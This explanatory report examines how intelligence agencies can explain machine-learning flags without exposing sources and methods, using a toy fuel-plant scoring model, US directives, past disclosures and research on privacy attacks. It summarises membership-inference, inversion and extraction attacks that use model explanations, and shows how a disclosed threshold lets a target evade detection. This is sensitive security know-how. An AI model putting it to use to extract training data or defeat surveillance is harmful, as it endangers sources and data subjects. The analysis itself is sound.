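# Explaining AI-Generated Intelligence Judgments While Protecting Sources and Methods

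## What must be explained, and what must be kept secret?

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can read, so they use machine-learning models to sort it. A model may flag one building in thousands of satellite images, one message in a day's intercepted traffic, or one traveller on a passenger list for attention. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the flag, and usually wants an explanation of why the model produced this output and not another. But the agency has reasons to withhold that explanation, because naming the model's inputs can expose sources and methods, which are the people, sensors, accesses and techniques the agency uses to obtain and process intelligence.

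Little information about the classified models is public. Most of the evidence on how explanations work comes from civilian machine-learning experiments, and most of the evidence on how agencies decide how much detail to share comes from practices that predate the models. This evidence may not apply to the classified models. The rules are easier to study, at least in the United States, where the government publishes many of its intelligence directives.

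### From the sensor to the decision

An invented case makes the problem easier to follow. An agency is looking for plants that make missile fuel. Its model takes three readings for each building, all on a scale from 0 to 1: how much heat the building gives off, how closely intercepted communications traffic around it resembles the traffic at known plants, and how well the owner's purchases match what fuel production needs. The model combines them with fixed weights,

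score = 0.5 × heat + 0.3 × intercepted traffic + 0.2 × purchases,

and flags any building that scores above 0.6. One building gives these figures:

| Input | Weight | Reading | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Intercepted traffic | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Purchases | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.75 |

The building scores 0.75, so the model flags it. A modern image or language model has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can write out its workings in one line. The toy model is useful because anyone can see all of it and check an explanation against the arithmetic.

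The flag starts with collection. A thermal sensor passes overhead, an intercept site records traffic, and someone obtains the purchase records. Technical staff turn this material into readings, the model computes its score, and the system sends the flag to an analyst with the supporting detail its designers chose to include. The analyst compares it with other reporting. Perhaps an old survey lists the site as a glassworks, which would also run hot. She then writes a judgment, reviewers check its reasoning and classification, and the finished report goes to a customer, the official or commander who uses it to decide or act. Each handover leaves out some detail, so the customer may read only a single sentence about a suspected plant and not know that heat supplied 0.45 of the 0.75.

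Customers are only some of the readers. A foreign partner service may have to decide whether to watch the building, and it will want to know whether the evidence is independent of anything it supplied. If the government freezes the owner's assets, a court may have to rule on the decision. Legislative committees, inspectors general, commissioners and specialist courts also oversee intelligence agencies. These overseers usually care less about this building than about whether the model works, and works lawfully, over thousands of buildings. They also face what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", an opaque model inside a secret institution.

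ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes a CIA plan to place "AI coworkers" inside the agency's analytics platforms. Deputy director Michael Ellis, who set out the plan in April, said they will help analysts draft and edit judgments and will triage material for human review, but will not do the thinking. The trade-press article relies on an official's description of the plan and gives no results. If one tool both selects the material and helps write the judgment, the reasons a customer reads may be partly the machine's, which makes it hard to separate the analyst's explanation from the model's.

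### What an explanation can look like

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. For the building, the obvious attribution is the last column of the table, which gives heat 60 per cent, intercepted traffic 32 and purchases 8. But the shares depend on the method. Many methods measure how much each input moves the score away from a baseline, such as a typical building. If a typical building reads 0.2 on all three inputs, it scores 0.2. The flagged building scores 0.55 higher, and heat accounts for 0.35 of that difference, traffic for 0.18 and purchases for 0.02. The share for purchases falls from 8 per cent to about 4, though the model and the building are the same.

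For pictures, the usual counterpart is a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that mattered most (the name doesn't refer to temperature). One way to make it is to cover small patches of the image in turn and record how far the score drops each time. Another is to calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel. In the fuel-plant case, the heat reading of 0.9 could itself come from a second model that examined a thermal image. An overlay might then show that the reading depended mostly on an exhaust stack and hardly at all on the roof.

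A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. The score is 0.15 above the threshold. A heat reading of 0.6 instead of 0.9 would have removed the flag, and so would a traffic reading of 0.3 instead of 0.8. Changing the purchase reading alone would not have removed it, since even a zero leaves the score at 0.69. An analyst can conclude that rechecking the thermal sensor is worth her time and chasing invoices probably isn't. But one flag usually has many true counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which to give.

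Some tools retrieve the labelled training examples that the model treats as most similar to the new case. The analyst might see three confirmed plants with the same layout and judge the resemblance for herself, without needing to understand the model.

The remaining forms are prose. A written rationale, by an analyst or a language model, sets out reasons in ordinary sentences. An analyst's rationale explains why she accepted the flag, and her reasons can be quite different from whatever made the model raise it. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, so a weighted sum does not produce one. The trace can omit something that drove the model's answer, even though it looks like a transcript of the process.

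An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually drove the output. The attribution in the table is faithful because it comes directly from the arithmetic that produced the score. With a neural network, attributions and overlays are approximations, often from a separate tool, and a fluent written explanation may have no connection to the computation. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong output. If the 0.9 came from a faulty sensor, a perfectly faithful attribution would still report that heat drove the score, even though the building is a glassworks.

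### Where the duty to explain comes from

American intelligence agencies owe explanations mainly to their customers, and the core of this duty predates the current AI models. The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the group of US agencies called the Intelligence Community, sets policy mainly through numbered directives. The most important here is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards*, dated January 2, 2015 in the Federation of American Scientists' index *Intelligence Community Directives*. ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind a judgment. They must also express and explain their uncertainty, distinguish information from assumptions, consider alternatives, and account for any change from earlier judgments.

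An analyst who wrote only that "the model scored the building 0.75" would fail most of those tests. The score is a weighted sum, not a probability, but a reader could easily take 0.75 to mean "likely", which ICD 203 defines as 55 to 80 per cent. The agency could treat the score as a rough probability only if it had looked at past buildings that scored about 0.75 and found that roughly three-quarters of them were plants. ICD 203 governs analytic products, so an alert that goes straight from a model to a watch officer may fall outside it.

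In its 2020 *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, the Intelligence Community promises "appropriate transparency" to the public and to customers about AI methods, applications and uses, but only "within the bounds of security, technology, and releasability by law and policy". The word "technology" seems to excuse an agency when nobody knows how to explain the model. A companion document, the AI Ethics Framework, is more direct. Its section on explainability and interpretability encourages staff to use methods that people can understand, as far as possible. But the framework is guidance for staff who buy, build or use AI, and a customer who gets no explanation cannot enforce it.

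Congress has given the Principles and the Framework some legal weight. Section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code, in the unofficial copy at congress.wiki, requires the Director to keep the community's AI policies consistent with both documents or with any successor guidance. The community's chief AI officer, or another officer the Director designates, must set testing standards in proportion to risk. Those standards must cover transparency and accountability as well as performance, safety and fairness, and the statute lists object detection and object recognition among the common uses. The policies must also specify how agencies should audit models, as necessary, and what documentation an auditor should get. These requirements concern standards and policies, and nothing in the section entitles a customer to the reasons for a particular flag. Because the section also accepts successor guidance,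 a later Director could weaken the commitment without going back to Congress.

ICD 505, published as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), turns this into working rules. Avril Haines, then the Director, signed it on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. A later technical amendment adjusted it to President Trump's orders on diversity programs but left it in force. Under ICD 505, staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace its recommendations. Staff can't usefully challenge a finding without some idea of its basis, so the directive implies a duty to explain, at least inside the agency, though it doesn't explicitly require explainability. It does explicitly require agencies to be able to audit their AI and to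 keep outputs traceable to inputs "to the maximum extent practicable". When relevant, agencies must also design systems so that analysts can meet ICD 203 and the separate rules on sourcing.

Under its rule on notice, recipients should learn, through a watermark for instance, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they are reading, unless operational needs, security, or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. This exception weakens the rule, because customers who don't know that a model was involved have no cause to ask how it works, while even a bare flag would let them ask for reasons.

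### The duty to protect, and who may read what

These demands for explanation conflict with a short and much older command to keep secrets. The National Security Act of 1947 made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure, and after the reforms of 2004 the duty passed to the new Director of National Intelligence. It is now in section 3024(i) of title 50. The courts have read it broadly. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court held that "intelligence sources" include anyone who supplies information the agency needs for its work, not only people who needed a promise of confidentiality before they would talk.

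The duty to protect is legally stronger than the duty to explain. It is set by statute, with no exception for customers who would find the details helpful. The duty to explain rests mostly on directives that the same Director issues and can amend, and the principles that Congress wrote into section 3334m include their own security limit. But section 3024(i), which sets the duty to protect, forbids only *unauthorized* disclosure. An explanation breaks no law if the right official approves it for the right reader, so each one requires a decision about who may receive how much. The section also requires the Director to set guidelines for removing source information so that reports can be shared more widely, and much of the practice of writing one judgment in several versions comes from this requirement.

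What a reader may see depends partly on clearance, an official finding that a person is trustworthy enough for a given level of classification. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, ranked by the damage that disclosure could do. Within a level, compartments limit access to readers approved for a particular source or program. Readers of any rank who have the right clearance and compartment must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever holds the information must judge that they require it for an authorized task.

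Suppose the thermal images of the fuel plant are Secret, the intercepted traffic belongs to a Top Secret compartment, and the purchase records came from a commercial supplier. An imagery analyst may then see the 0.9 for heat but none of the evidence behind the 0.8 for traffic. A customs official working on export controls may have a valid need to know about the purchases but no clearance for the rest. Only someone cleared for the intercept compartment can read the whole table, and that person may not be the one who has to act.

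ICD 505, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires each agency's chief AI officer to determine whether a model has a "reasonable potential" to reveal or recreate the classified data it has been exposed to. If it does, its outputs by default take the highest classification and the most restrictive markings of all that data, though staff can apply a different marking where established classification guidance warrants it. The model's outputs presumably include any attribution or rationale it generates. If so, and if the fuel-plant model had this potential, both its flag and its explanation would start out in the intercept compartment, even for a reader who wanted to know only about the heat. Outputs from a model without that potential get the same classification as comparable data produced without AI. Classification therefore depends heavily on this technical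 finding, but the directive provides no test for it and leaves the intelligence community's chief AI officer to develop guidelines. Officials who set the classification must also consider compilation, the possibility that individually harmless items become secret when combined.

### The rules in late 2026

The presidential policy above these directives has changed. ICD 505 drew on National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024, and on a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). One aim of the framework was for government personnel to have "trust and confidence" in the AI systems they used. On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose main purpose is speed. It directs agencies to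 adopt the most advanced commercial models quickly, buy from several vendors, and ensure that no company can switch off or alter a system that a mission depends on.

NSPM-11 requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one continues to do so in varied circumstances, including some it was not meant for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior towards a set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The memorandum does not mention explainability, either in this list or in the research that agencies are to prioritize. A model could therefore meet all four definitions even if nobody could explain why it flagged a particular building.

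Whether the omission matters is debatable. Controllability may indirectly require some explanation, because corrective action often needs a diagnosis, which is a kind of explanation. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties, which would be hard to manage if they knew nothing about how a system reaches its results. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, which calls the standard precise, takes it to mean in practice a system that is secure, tested before deployment, monitored in use and severable. An agency can do all of those things without examining how the system works internally. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, is harsher and dismisses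 the references to constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service".

The detail was supposed to come in a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both of which the White House ordered to be completed within 90 days, by September 3. As of late 2026, neither appears to be public. That is expected for the annex, while the policy may be in force but unpublished, or simply late. Searches for the policy may need to include the term "super intelligence", because a recent executive order directs agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

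It is not entirely clear which older guidance remains in force. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" but does not list what that covers. It almost certainly covers the 2024 framework, which was issued as NSM-25's companion. Section 3334m remains in force because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum, and the ethics principles and ICD 203 both predate NSM-25 and do not depend on it. The status of ICD 505 is less clear. Its stated aims include advancing NSM-25, and its risk-management framework and impact assessments must follow texts that are no longer in force. Its rules on accountability, notice, classification and analytic standards do not depend on those texts, and the directive also cites the National Security Act and the 2023 law behind section 3334m as authority. The FAS index records withdrawals and still lists ICD 505 without one, but this is weak evidence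 because the latest change it shows dates from March 2025, well before NSPM-11. Agencies must in any case revise their policies once the new guidance exists, and the parts of ICD 505 built on NSM-25 will have to be rewritten or dropped.

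## How can an explanation give away a source or a collection method?

An explanation does no damage if it stays with a cleared analyst, but governments also give reasons to persuade foreign leaders, defend decisions in court and justify military action. Any of these can reveal the details to the people the agency is watching. No public case seems to involve an explanation from a classified model, so the best evidence of how targets respond comes from older disclosures, in which officials explained human judgments.

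### What the plant's owner could learn

Suppose the owner of the suspected fuel plant gets hold of the table of contributions, which lists 0.45 for heat, 0.24 for intercepted traffic and 0.06 for purchases. The heat figure may not surprise him, since he probably assumes satellites pass overhead. The traffic figure is much more useful to him, because he now knows someone is intercepting communications around the building. He can switch to couriers without finding out which link was compromised. The purchases figure could put people in danger, because if one trading firm handled all the orders, he will suspect its staff of passing on the records.

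Deleting the traffic line may not help. Heat and purchases together contribute 0.51, and the model flags nothing at or below 0.6. An owner who knows the threshold and those two contributions can infer from the flag that something else contributed more than 0.09. If the agency also leaves in the total of 0.75, he can calculate that the missing contribution is exactly 0.24.

A missing input reveals a gap in collection. The three contributions add up to the whole score, so neither an informant's report nor a count of lorries at the gate contributed to it. If the owner believes the table is complete, he may decide it is safe to bring in chemicals by road. An American court accepted a similar inference in a case described in the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which anyone can request federal records. The State Department had argued that an expert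 could look at a gap in an alphabetical list of countries and predict which country belonged there.

Precise detail in an explanation reveals how good the sensor is. Saying that a building is hot reveals little, but an overlay that distinguishes a two-metre exhaust stack from the surrounding roof shows that the sensor can resolve objects of that size. The building's owner can then start to work out what is too small for the sensor to detect.

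For example, on August 30, 2019, President Trump tweeted a photograph from a classified briefing that showed an Iranian launch site where a rocket had exploded. The image was so sharp that Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, at first thought a drone had taken it, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* (2022). Janes (2019) reported that analysts used the shadows to date the image to between 9 and 10 a.m. GMT on August 29 and identified the satellite as USA-224. Within days, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2019) quoted one astronomer's estimate that the satellite had been about 382 kilometres from the launch pad and had a 2.4-metre mirror.

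The photograph mainly confirmed what outsiders already suspected. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is roughly 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width, which is about 11 centimetres for green light and these figures. Anyone who believed the mirror estimate could have done much the same calculation before the tweet. Robert Cardillo, who ran the agency that produced the image until earlier that year, told Michigan Public he was certain that other countries had learned from it. But he described the idea that Russia and Iran had studied it as "my assumption", and there seems to be no public evidence that Iran hid its launches any better afterwards. The disclosure also achieved very little. MPR News' *President Trump tweets sensitive surveillance image of Iran* (2019) points out that NPR had already reported the failed launch from commercial satellite pictures.

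Dates and times reveal when the agency is looking and how long it takes to understand what it has collected. If the thermal image dates from 2 a.m. on Tuesday and the flag from Friday, the owner learns the time of one satellite pass and can guess at a delay of about three days. If he learns a few more pass times, he might be able to run the furnaces between passes. An unnamed official revealed a delay in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paper Says U.S. Knew Iran Paid for Beirut Blasts*. While discussing intercepts about the bombings of Americans in Beirut, the official told a newspaper that some tapes went unanalyzed for months.

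A threshold is probably the most useful detail to the owner, because it shows him how much he has to hide. "The flag would lift if heat fell to 0.6" is a good counterfactual explanation for an analyst, but the owner can use it as an instruction. If the reading is proportional to the heat the building gives off, he needs to shield only a third of that heat. If he also knows the weights, he can look for an easier option, such as cutting heat to 0.75 and traffic to 0.55, which also lowers the score to 0.6. The agency might then see the score fall and conclude that the plant had closed, which would be worse than knowing it had lost a source.

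Courts have allowed agencies to keep thresholds secret. The Department of Justice guide cites a 1985 ruling that let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold the number of attackers a nuclear facility should be able to repel, because attackers could use it to calculate how large a force to bring. Another court protected the minimum detection rates and false-alarm rates of airport explosive detectors. This is a problem for people who review models, because error rates are among the first things they ask for.

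The analyst and the plant's owner want largely the same details. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Explainable AI* (2021), the scientist Mark Greaves argues that data on nuclear proliferation are so sparse that a model must give explanations people can check against their own expertise. To check the fuel-plant flag properly, an analyst would need to know when the satellite took the image, how much detail it shows and how far the score lies above the threshold.

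### What past disclosures cost

The best-documented loss followed the bombing of La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, in April 1986. According to a formerly top-secret history by the NSA, the US agency that intercepts communications, the agency had intercepted three Libyan messages. The first indicated that Libya's embassy in East Berlin would attack Americans, the second told Libyans to watch for results the next morning, and the third claimed success after the bomb went off. On April 14 President Reagan announced air strikes on Libya and justified them by giving the date, substance, sender and recipient of each message. He didn't mention interception, but the agency's historian wrote that the information "could only have been SIGINT", meaning signals intelligence.

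Four days later, Tripoli ordered the foreign posts of the organization involved to stop sending messages in cipher, according to the NSA history. The NSA has an obvious interest in showing that disclosures do harm, but its historian was writing for colleagues with clearances, not for a judge or the press, and the order is a specific, dated event. How much the speech was to blame is less clear, because a magazine article of April 7 had already indicated that the United States was reading Libya's messages, and more press reports followed the speech. The next passage is redacted, so the released text doesn't show how long the silence lasted.

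The leaks also reduced American readers' access to intelligence reports. The NSA created a new compartment, Spectre, for reports on terrorism, and at first allowed only paper copies, delivered to approved people. The State Department and the National Security Council staff complained that the system was slow and covered reports that didn't look sensitive, so the NSA had to loosen the rules. The speech was detailed, but it didn't convince everyone. West Germany challenged the evidence, and some of the NSA's own experts had doubts about the handling of the messages, according to Hersh, in *Target Qaddafi*.

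Targets can also draw the wrong conclusion. On March 27, after the first intercept, the State Department had warned East Germany's envoy in Washington that Libyans were plotting an attack in West Berlin. The NSA historian wrote that East German files, which the Americans obtained after the Cold War, show that officials there took this as proof of an American agent in the planning group. US officials later said there was no human source. The mistake helped to hide the interception, but it could have been fatal for anyone the East Germans suspected.

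The United States failed to predict India's nuclear tests of May 1998, but that failure is harder to blame on an earlier disclosure. In 1995, American analysts had spotted preparations for a test in satellite images of the Pokhran range. According to Clark (2021), Ambassador Frank Wisner demanded that India stop, and Indian officials asked why the United States thought a test was coming. Wisner showed them the images, including the vehicle and equipment movements that had revealed the preparations. India suspended the test but, Clark writes, had "learned a valuable lesson". A declassified telegram published by the National Security Archive shows that the State Department was sending India a protest that December.

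The warning failed in 1998, and some evidence supports Clark's view of the cause. The CIA said that India "went to some lengths to conceal" its activities, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported, and analysts told The Independent that India seemed to have timed the work to fall in gaps between satellite passes. But the agency was also too slow to use evidence that a satellite had collected. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reported that none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert when the first clear signs arrived, because recent images had shown nothing unusual. Shortly after 3 a.m. on May 11, an analyst saw a photograph of fences coming down at the site. Experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive, by which time India had gone public, Rediff (1998) reported, citing the Washington Post.

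There were other reasons for the surprise. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* reports that many observers thought the governing party's promise to "induct" nuclear weapons should alone have alerted analysts. The South Asia specialist C. Christine Fair points out that the United States had also missed some earlier preparations. And according to Geospatial World, someone had leaked to American newspapers that satellites had seen the 1995 preparations, so India didn't need Wisner to find that out. The images he showed probably helped India decide what to hide, but nobody can say how much. Showing them may still have been worthwhile, since the American pressure they supported delayed a test for more than two years.

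### What many explanations reveal together

If an agency explained every flag, readers could also combine separately harmless disclosures to infer something secret, a problem called aggregation. Suppose the agency released explanations for ten flagged plants and named intercepted traffic as a contributor at six of them. The government that owns the plants checks its records and finds that those six all use one brand of encrypted radio, while the other four use different brands. If the brand had nothing to do with the interception, a match this exact would occur by chance only once in 210 times, because there are 210 ways to choose six plants from ten. The government can infer that the agency is probably intercepting that brand and replace those radios, even though none of the explanations mentioned a radio. Many explanations can also help an outsider reconstruct the model's weights.

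Something similar happened after Reagan's speech, which didn't mention any equipment. Libya used cipher machines made by Crypto AG, a company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. Iran also used them, knew that Libya did, and grew increasingly worried about its own machines, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*. By the early 1980s, Crypto AG machines were supplying more than half of the intelligence gathered by the NSA group covering countries outside the Soviet bloc and Asia. Iran did not act on its suspicions for six years, and a delay that long makes it hard to trace a loss to any one disclosure.

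Private individuals can aggregate information too, not just foreign intelligence services. For *The Puzzle Palace* (1982), the writer James Bamford assembled a detailed picture of the NSA, mostly from unclassified pieces. He requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act, found copies of the agency's staff newsletter in a library, noted diplomatic license plates in its car park and interviewed retired officials. According to the NSA history, what a former director told him was "technically unclassified" but helped him complete "his mosaic". The exception was properly classified material on the NSA's relationship with its British counterpart, which the Justice Department had released by mistake.

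US law recognizes in two forms the danger that minor details can reveal a secret when combined. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the items do not reveal separately. The mosaic theory is broader because it also covers what readers could add from public sources. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in *CIA v. Sims*, reasoning that a detail that looks trivial to the uninformed may matter a great deal to someone who knows the wider context.

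According to the Department of Justice guide, an agency that makes this argument in court must show only that disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security, and courts accept that any such prediction is "speculative to some extent". Judges ask whether the prediction is reasonable, specific, plausible and made in good faith, not whether they agree with it. The agency doesn't have to identify anyone who has actually put the pieces together.

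Almost everyone accepts that pieces of information can be worth more together than apart, but critics dispute how agencies use this idea. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) accepts it as a fact and notes that governments usually offer it as an argument, for example for withholding information. They have done so more often since the September 11 attacks, according to Just Security. As a law student, the legal scholar David Pozen argued that the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse, as he explained in WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. The theory is easy to abuse because an official can always imagine a reader who holds the missing piece, and the person asking for the record cannot prove that no such reader exists.

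Courts do sometimes challenge agencies. In 2019, an appeals court found that the FBI had not adequately explained how it handled a request for files on its own use of the mosaic theory, according to Justia's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019). These cases also concern release to the public, which includes every hostile intelligence service. The mosaic argument is weaker against a cleared auditor who reads a hundred explanations in a secure room, because the agency knows who is combining them.

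### When the claimed harm is doubtful

Officials have an incentive to withhold too much. A leak has visible consequences and often someone to blame, while an analyst who accepts a bad flag because nobody showed her the reasons may never learn it was bad. The executive order tries to correct for this by telling officials not to classify information when they have "significant doubt" about the need, and by forbidding them to use classification to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment. Yet Spectre covered reports that its own readers thought harmless, and the NSA relaxed the rules only after those readers complained.

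Secrets also lose value as technology spreads. Cardillo told Michigan Public that satellite imagery had become less sensitive because so many commercial pictures were available. When officials wanted to publish a classified image, he often suggested a less detailed commercial one instead. The same could work for the fuel plant if a commercial thermal image showed the hot stack.

Sometimes disclosure is worth more than the secrecy it gives up. In the 1980s the NSA traced the finances of a front company for the Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian terrorist group. American officials then published a small book on how the group operated and gave it to governments of countries where it had offices. Those governments closed the offices, and Abu Nidal began to suspect everyone around him of betrayal. According to the NSA history, his organization practically dissolved in a wave of executions in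 1987. The disclosure worked partly because it showed the group that someone knew about its operations without revealing how they knew.

Perhaps the most repeated claim of harm concerns Osama bin Laden's satellite phone. The 9/11 Commission, as quoted in The Washington Times (2005), reported that al-Qaeda's leaders had stopped using a means of communication "almost immediately after a leak to The Washington Times". But according to a mailing-list post titled *Bin Laden satphones*, the newspaper's article of August 21, 1998 mentioned only that bin Laden kept in touch by computer and satellite phone, and did not mention interception. Other news organizations had already reported that he had such a phone. Glenn Kessler of The Washington Post, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, traced the first report to 1996, found that its source was the Taliban, and concluded that the story of a damaging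 leak "appears to be an urban myth".

Kessler told WNYC Studios that a more likely cause was the dozens of cruise missiles the United States had fired at bin Laden that August, which missed him by a couple of hours. But another journalist, Ronald Kessler, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that CIA officials blamed a different article, which the Washington Post had published on August 17. Their explanation is better than a guess from timing, but it is still the agency's belief about bin Laden's motives, and nobody seems to have produced direct evidence of why he stopped.

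Bin Laden probably already knew that others could listen to his calls. Even amateurs could tap the phone network with homemade antennas and cheap scanners, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *How the plotters slipped U.S. net*. But he may not have known that American satellites could locate him, and learning that might have saved his life. By late 2001 he believed the Americans were tracking his phone, and he used it to mislead them. CBS News' *Osama's Satellite Phone Switcheroo* reported that as US forces closed in on him at Tora Bora, a bodyguard carried the phone in another direction. The pursuers caught the bodyguard with the phone, and bin Laden escaped.

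## What do explanations reveal about the training data and the model?

An explanation can expose an agency's files and models as well as its sensors. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Inversion recovers the input behind an output, and model extraction copies the model.

All the measurements come from civilian models that classify data such as shopping histories, patient records and small photographs. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations: 13 on extraction, nine on membership and four on inversion, with one study counted twice. It concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

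### Was this record in the training data?

Suppose the agency trained its model on 2,000 buildings, including several dozen fuel plants it had already confirmed. A foreign government that could tell which of its sites were in the training data would learn which plants the agency already knew about. If the model reads messages instead, the government might learn that the agency has a copy of a particular letter that perhaps only four people ever had.

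The attack works because many models behave differently on the records they trained on. *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) was the first paper to show that explanations can reveal whether a record was in the training data. It illustrates the difference in behavior with a model that has a single weight and trains on just two points, −1 and +1. After one round of training, a small change in the input moves the output about equally at +1 and at 0.5, which is not in the training data. After 1,000 rounds, the model has become so confident about +1 that its sensitivity there has fallen to 0.007, while at 0.5 it is still 0.206, about 30 times as high.

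A gradient explanation gives this sensitivity as one number for each input. An attacker who has a complete copy of a record can therefore submit it, add up the sizes of the numbers returned, and guess that the record was in the training data if the total is low. To decide what counts as low, the attacker needs explanations for other records whose status is already known. In one experiment by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker started with 7,000 known members and 7,000 known non-members.

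This attack would fail completely on the fuel-plant model. The model's score is a weighted sum, so its gradient is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for every building, whether or not the agency used that building in training.

On real data, the attack worked on shopping records with 600 yes-or-no entries each and on hospital records from Texas. It did no better than guessing on two datasets with far fewer inputs, and it failed on photographs. Experiments with artificial data suggested that the number of inputs was one reason for the difference, since the signal was almost absent below about 100 inputs and appeared between 1,000 and 10,000. The attack also did better against models that had overfitted, which means they had partly memorized their training data instead of learning a general rule.

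Some explanations show the training examples that most influenced an output. These leak training data far more directly, because each one includes some of it. Shokri and colleagues requested an explanation for each training record and checked whether the examples included that record. They then tried to recover as much of the training data as possible with carefully chosen queries.

| Training data | Records revealed, 1 example shown | 5 examples | 10 examples | Records recovered with chosen queries |
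|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% | 1,790 of 1,800 |
| Diabetes patients | 33% | 63% | 75% | about 81 of 2,000 |
| Personal incomes | 10% | 21% | 28% | about 92 of 2,000 |

Whenever the attack found a record, it next tried inputs on which that record had no influence, so the explanation had to show a different one. It can repeat this step about as many times as each record has features. Each photograph had 2,048 features, which was more than the number of photographs, and the attack recovered almost all of them. The patient records had only 127 features and the income records 104, so the attack soon ran out of new inputs to try.

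Unusual records were often the most exposed. Pictures of birds made up 0.6 per cent of the dog-and-fish collection, but the tool revealed 64 per cent of them when it showed a single example, against 16 per cent of all pictures. With five examples, it revealed the records of every patient under ten. People under 20 were also a small group in the income data, but the tool revealed almost none of them, probably because their low incomes were easy to predict. An agency's records of confirmed fuel plants are likely to be few and varied, which would make them more exposed, like the bird pictures.

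Later attacks have found leaks where the first one found none. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three image collections. They trained a "shadow" model to imitate the target, then trained an attack on the shadow model's explanations, since they knew which images that model had trained on. They measured the share of training images the attack caught while wrongly marking only 0.1 per cent of the others, a level at which guessing would catch 0.1 per cent of the training images.

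On small photographs of everyday objects, the attack identified 4.9 per cent of the training images through Integrated Gradients, which averages the sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the image. It identified 10.3 per cent through LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. On traffic signs, the figures were 43.5 and 21.5 per cent. Shokri and colleagues had found no leakage from LIME in their tests, and conjectured that the same was true of similar methods. The failure of one attack is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is safe.

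The *DeepLeak* figures are close to a worst case. The attacker already had some of the target's training images, and the researchers ran each attack from 20 random starting points and kept the best result. When the attacker had none of those images, the share of members (images in the training data) it identified through LIME fell from 10.3 to 4.6 per cent, although Integrated Gradients leaked slightly more than before. A more serious doubt is that the attack may have learned partly to recognize the kind of image, which is easier than recognizing a training record. When the researchers trained it on members and non-members of the same kind, it identified between 0.07 and 0.52 per cent of members, hardly better than guessing. The high figures appeared only after they took the shadow model's non-members from a different kind of data.

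The explanation may also account for only part of an attack's success. Oksuz and colleagues argue that an attack should be compared with one by the same attacker, using the same method, but without the explanation. Few studies do this. In one that does, on recordings of brain activity, adding counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent. In another, the attack beat most of the older attacks even without explanations.

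### Recovering what went into the flag

Inversion does not require the record to have been in the training data, so it can target the case being explained, such as the suspected fuel plant.

The contributions for that building were 0.45, 0.24 and 0.06. Anyone who knows the weights can divide each contribution by its weight to recover the original readings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Measuring contributions from a baseline does not hide the readings. If the explanation compares the building with a typical one whose readings are all 0.2, heat contributes 0.35, and 0.35 ÷ 0.5 + 0.2 is again 0.9. An agency that marked the traffic reading Top Secret and the traffic contribution Secret would have classified the same fact at two levels.

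The second calculation is a simple case of a general result. Shapley values are a popular form of feature attribution that averages each input's effect over every combination of the other inputs. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi showed that an attacker can recover the private input without error if the model is linear and the Shapley values are exact. With more complex models, the attacker has to estimate the input. Luo and colleagues did this on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They submitted their own inputs, learned how the explanations varied with them, and worked backwards from another customer's explanation to that customer's data. They most reliably recovered the most important inputs, which are the ones an analyst would most want to see explained.

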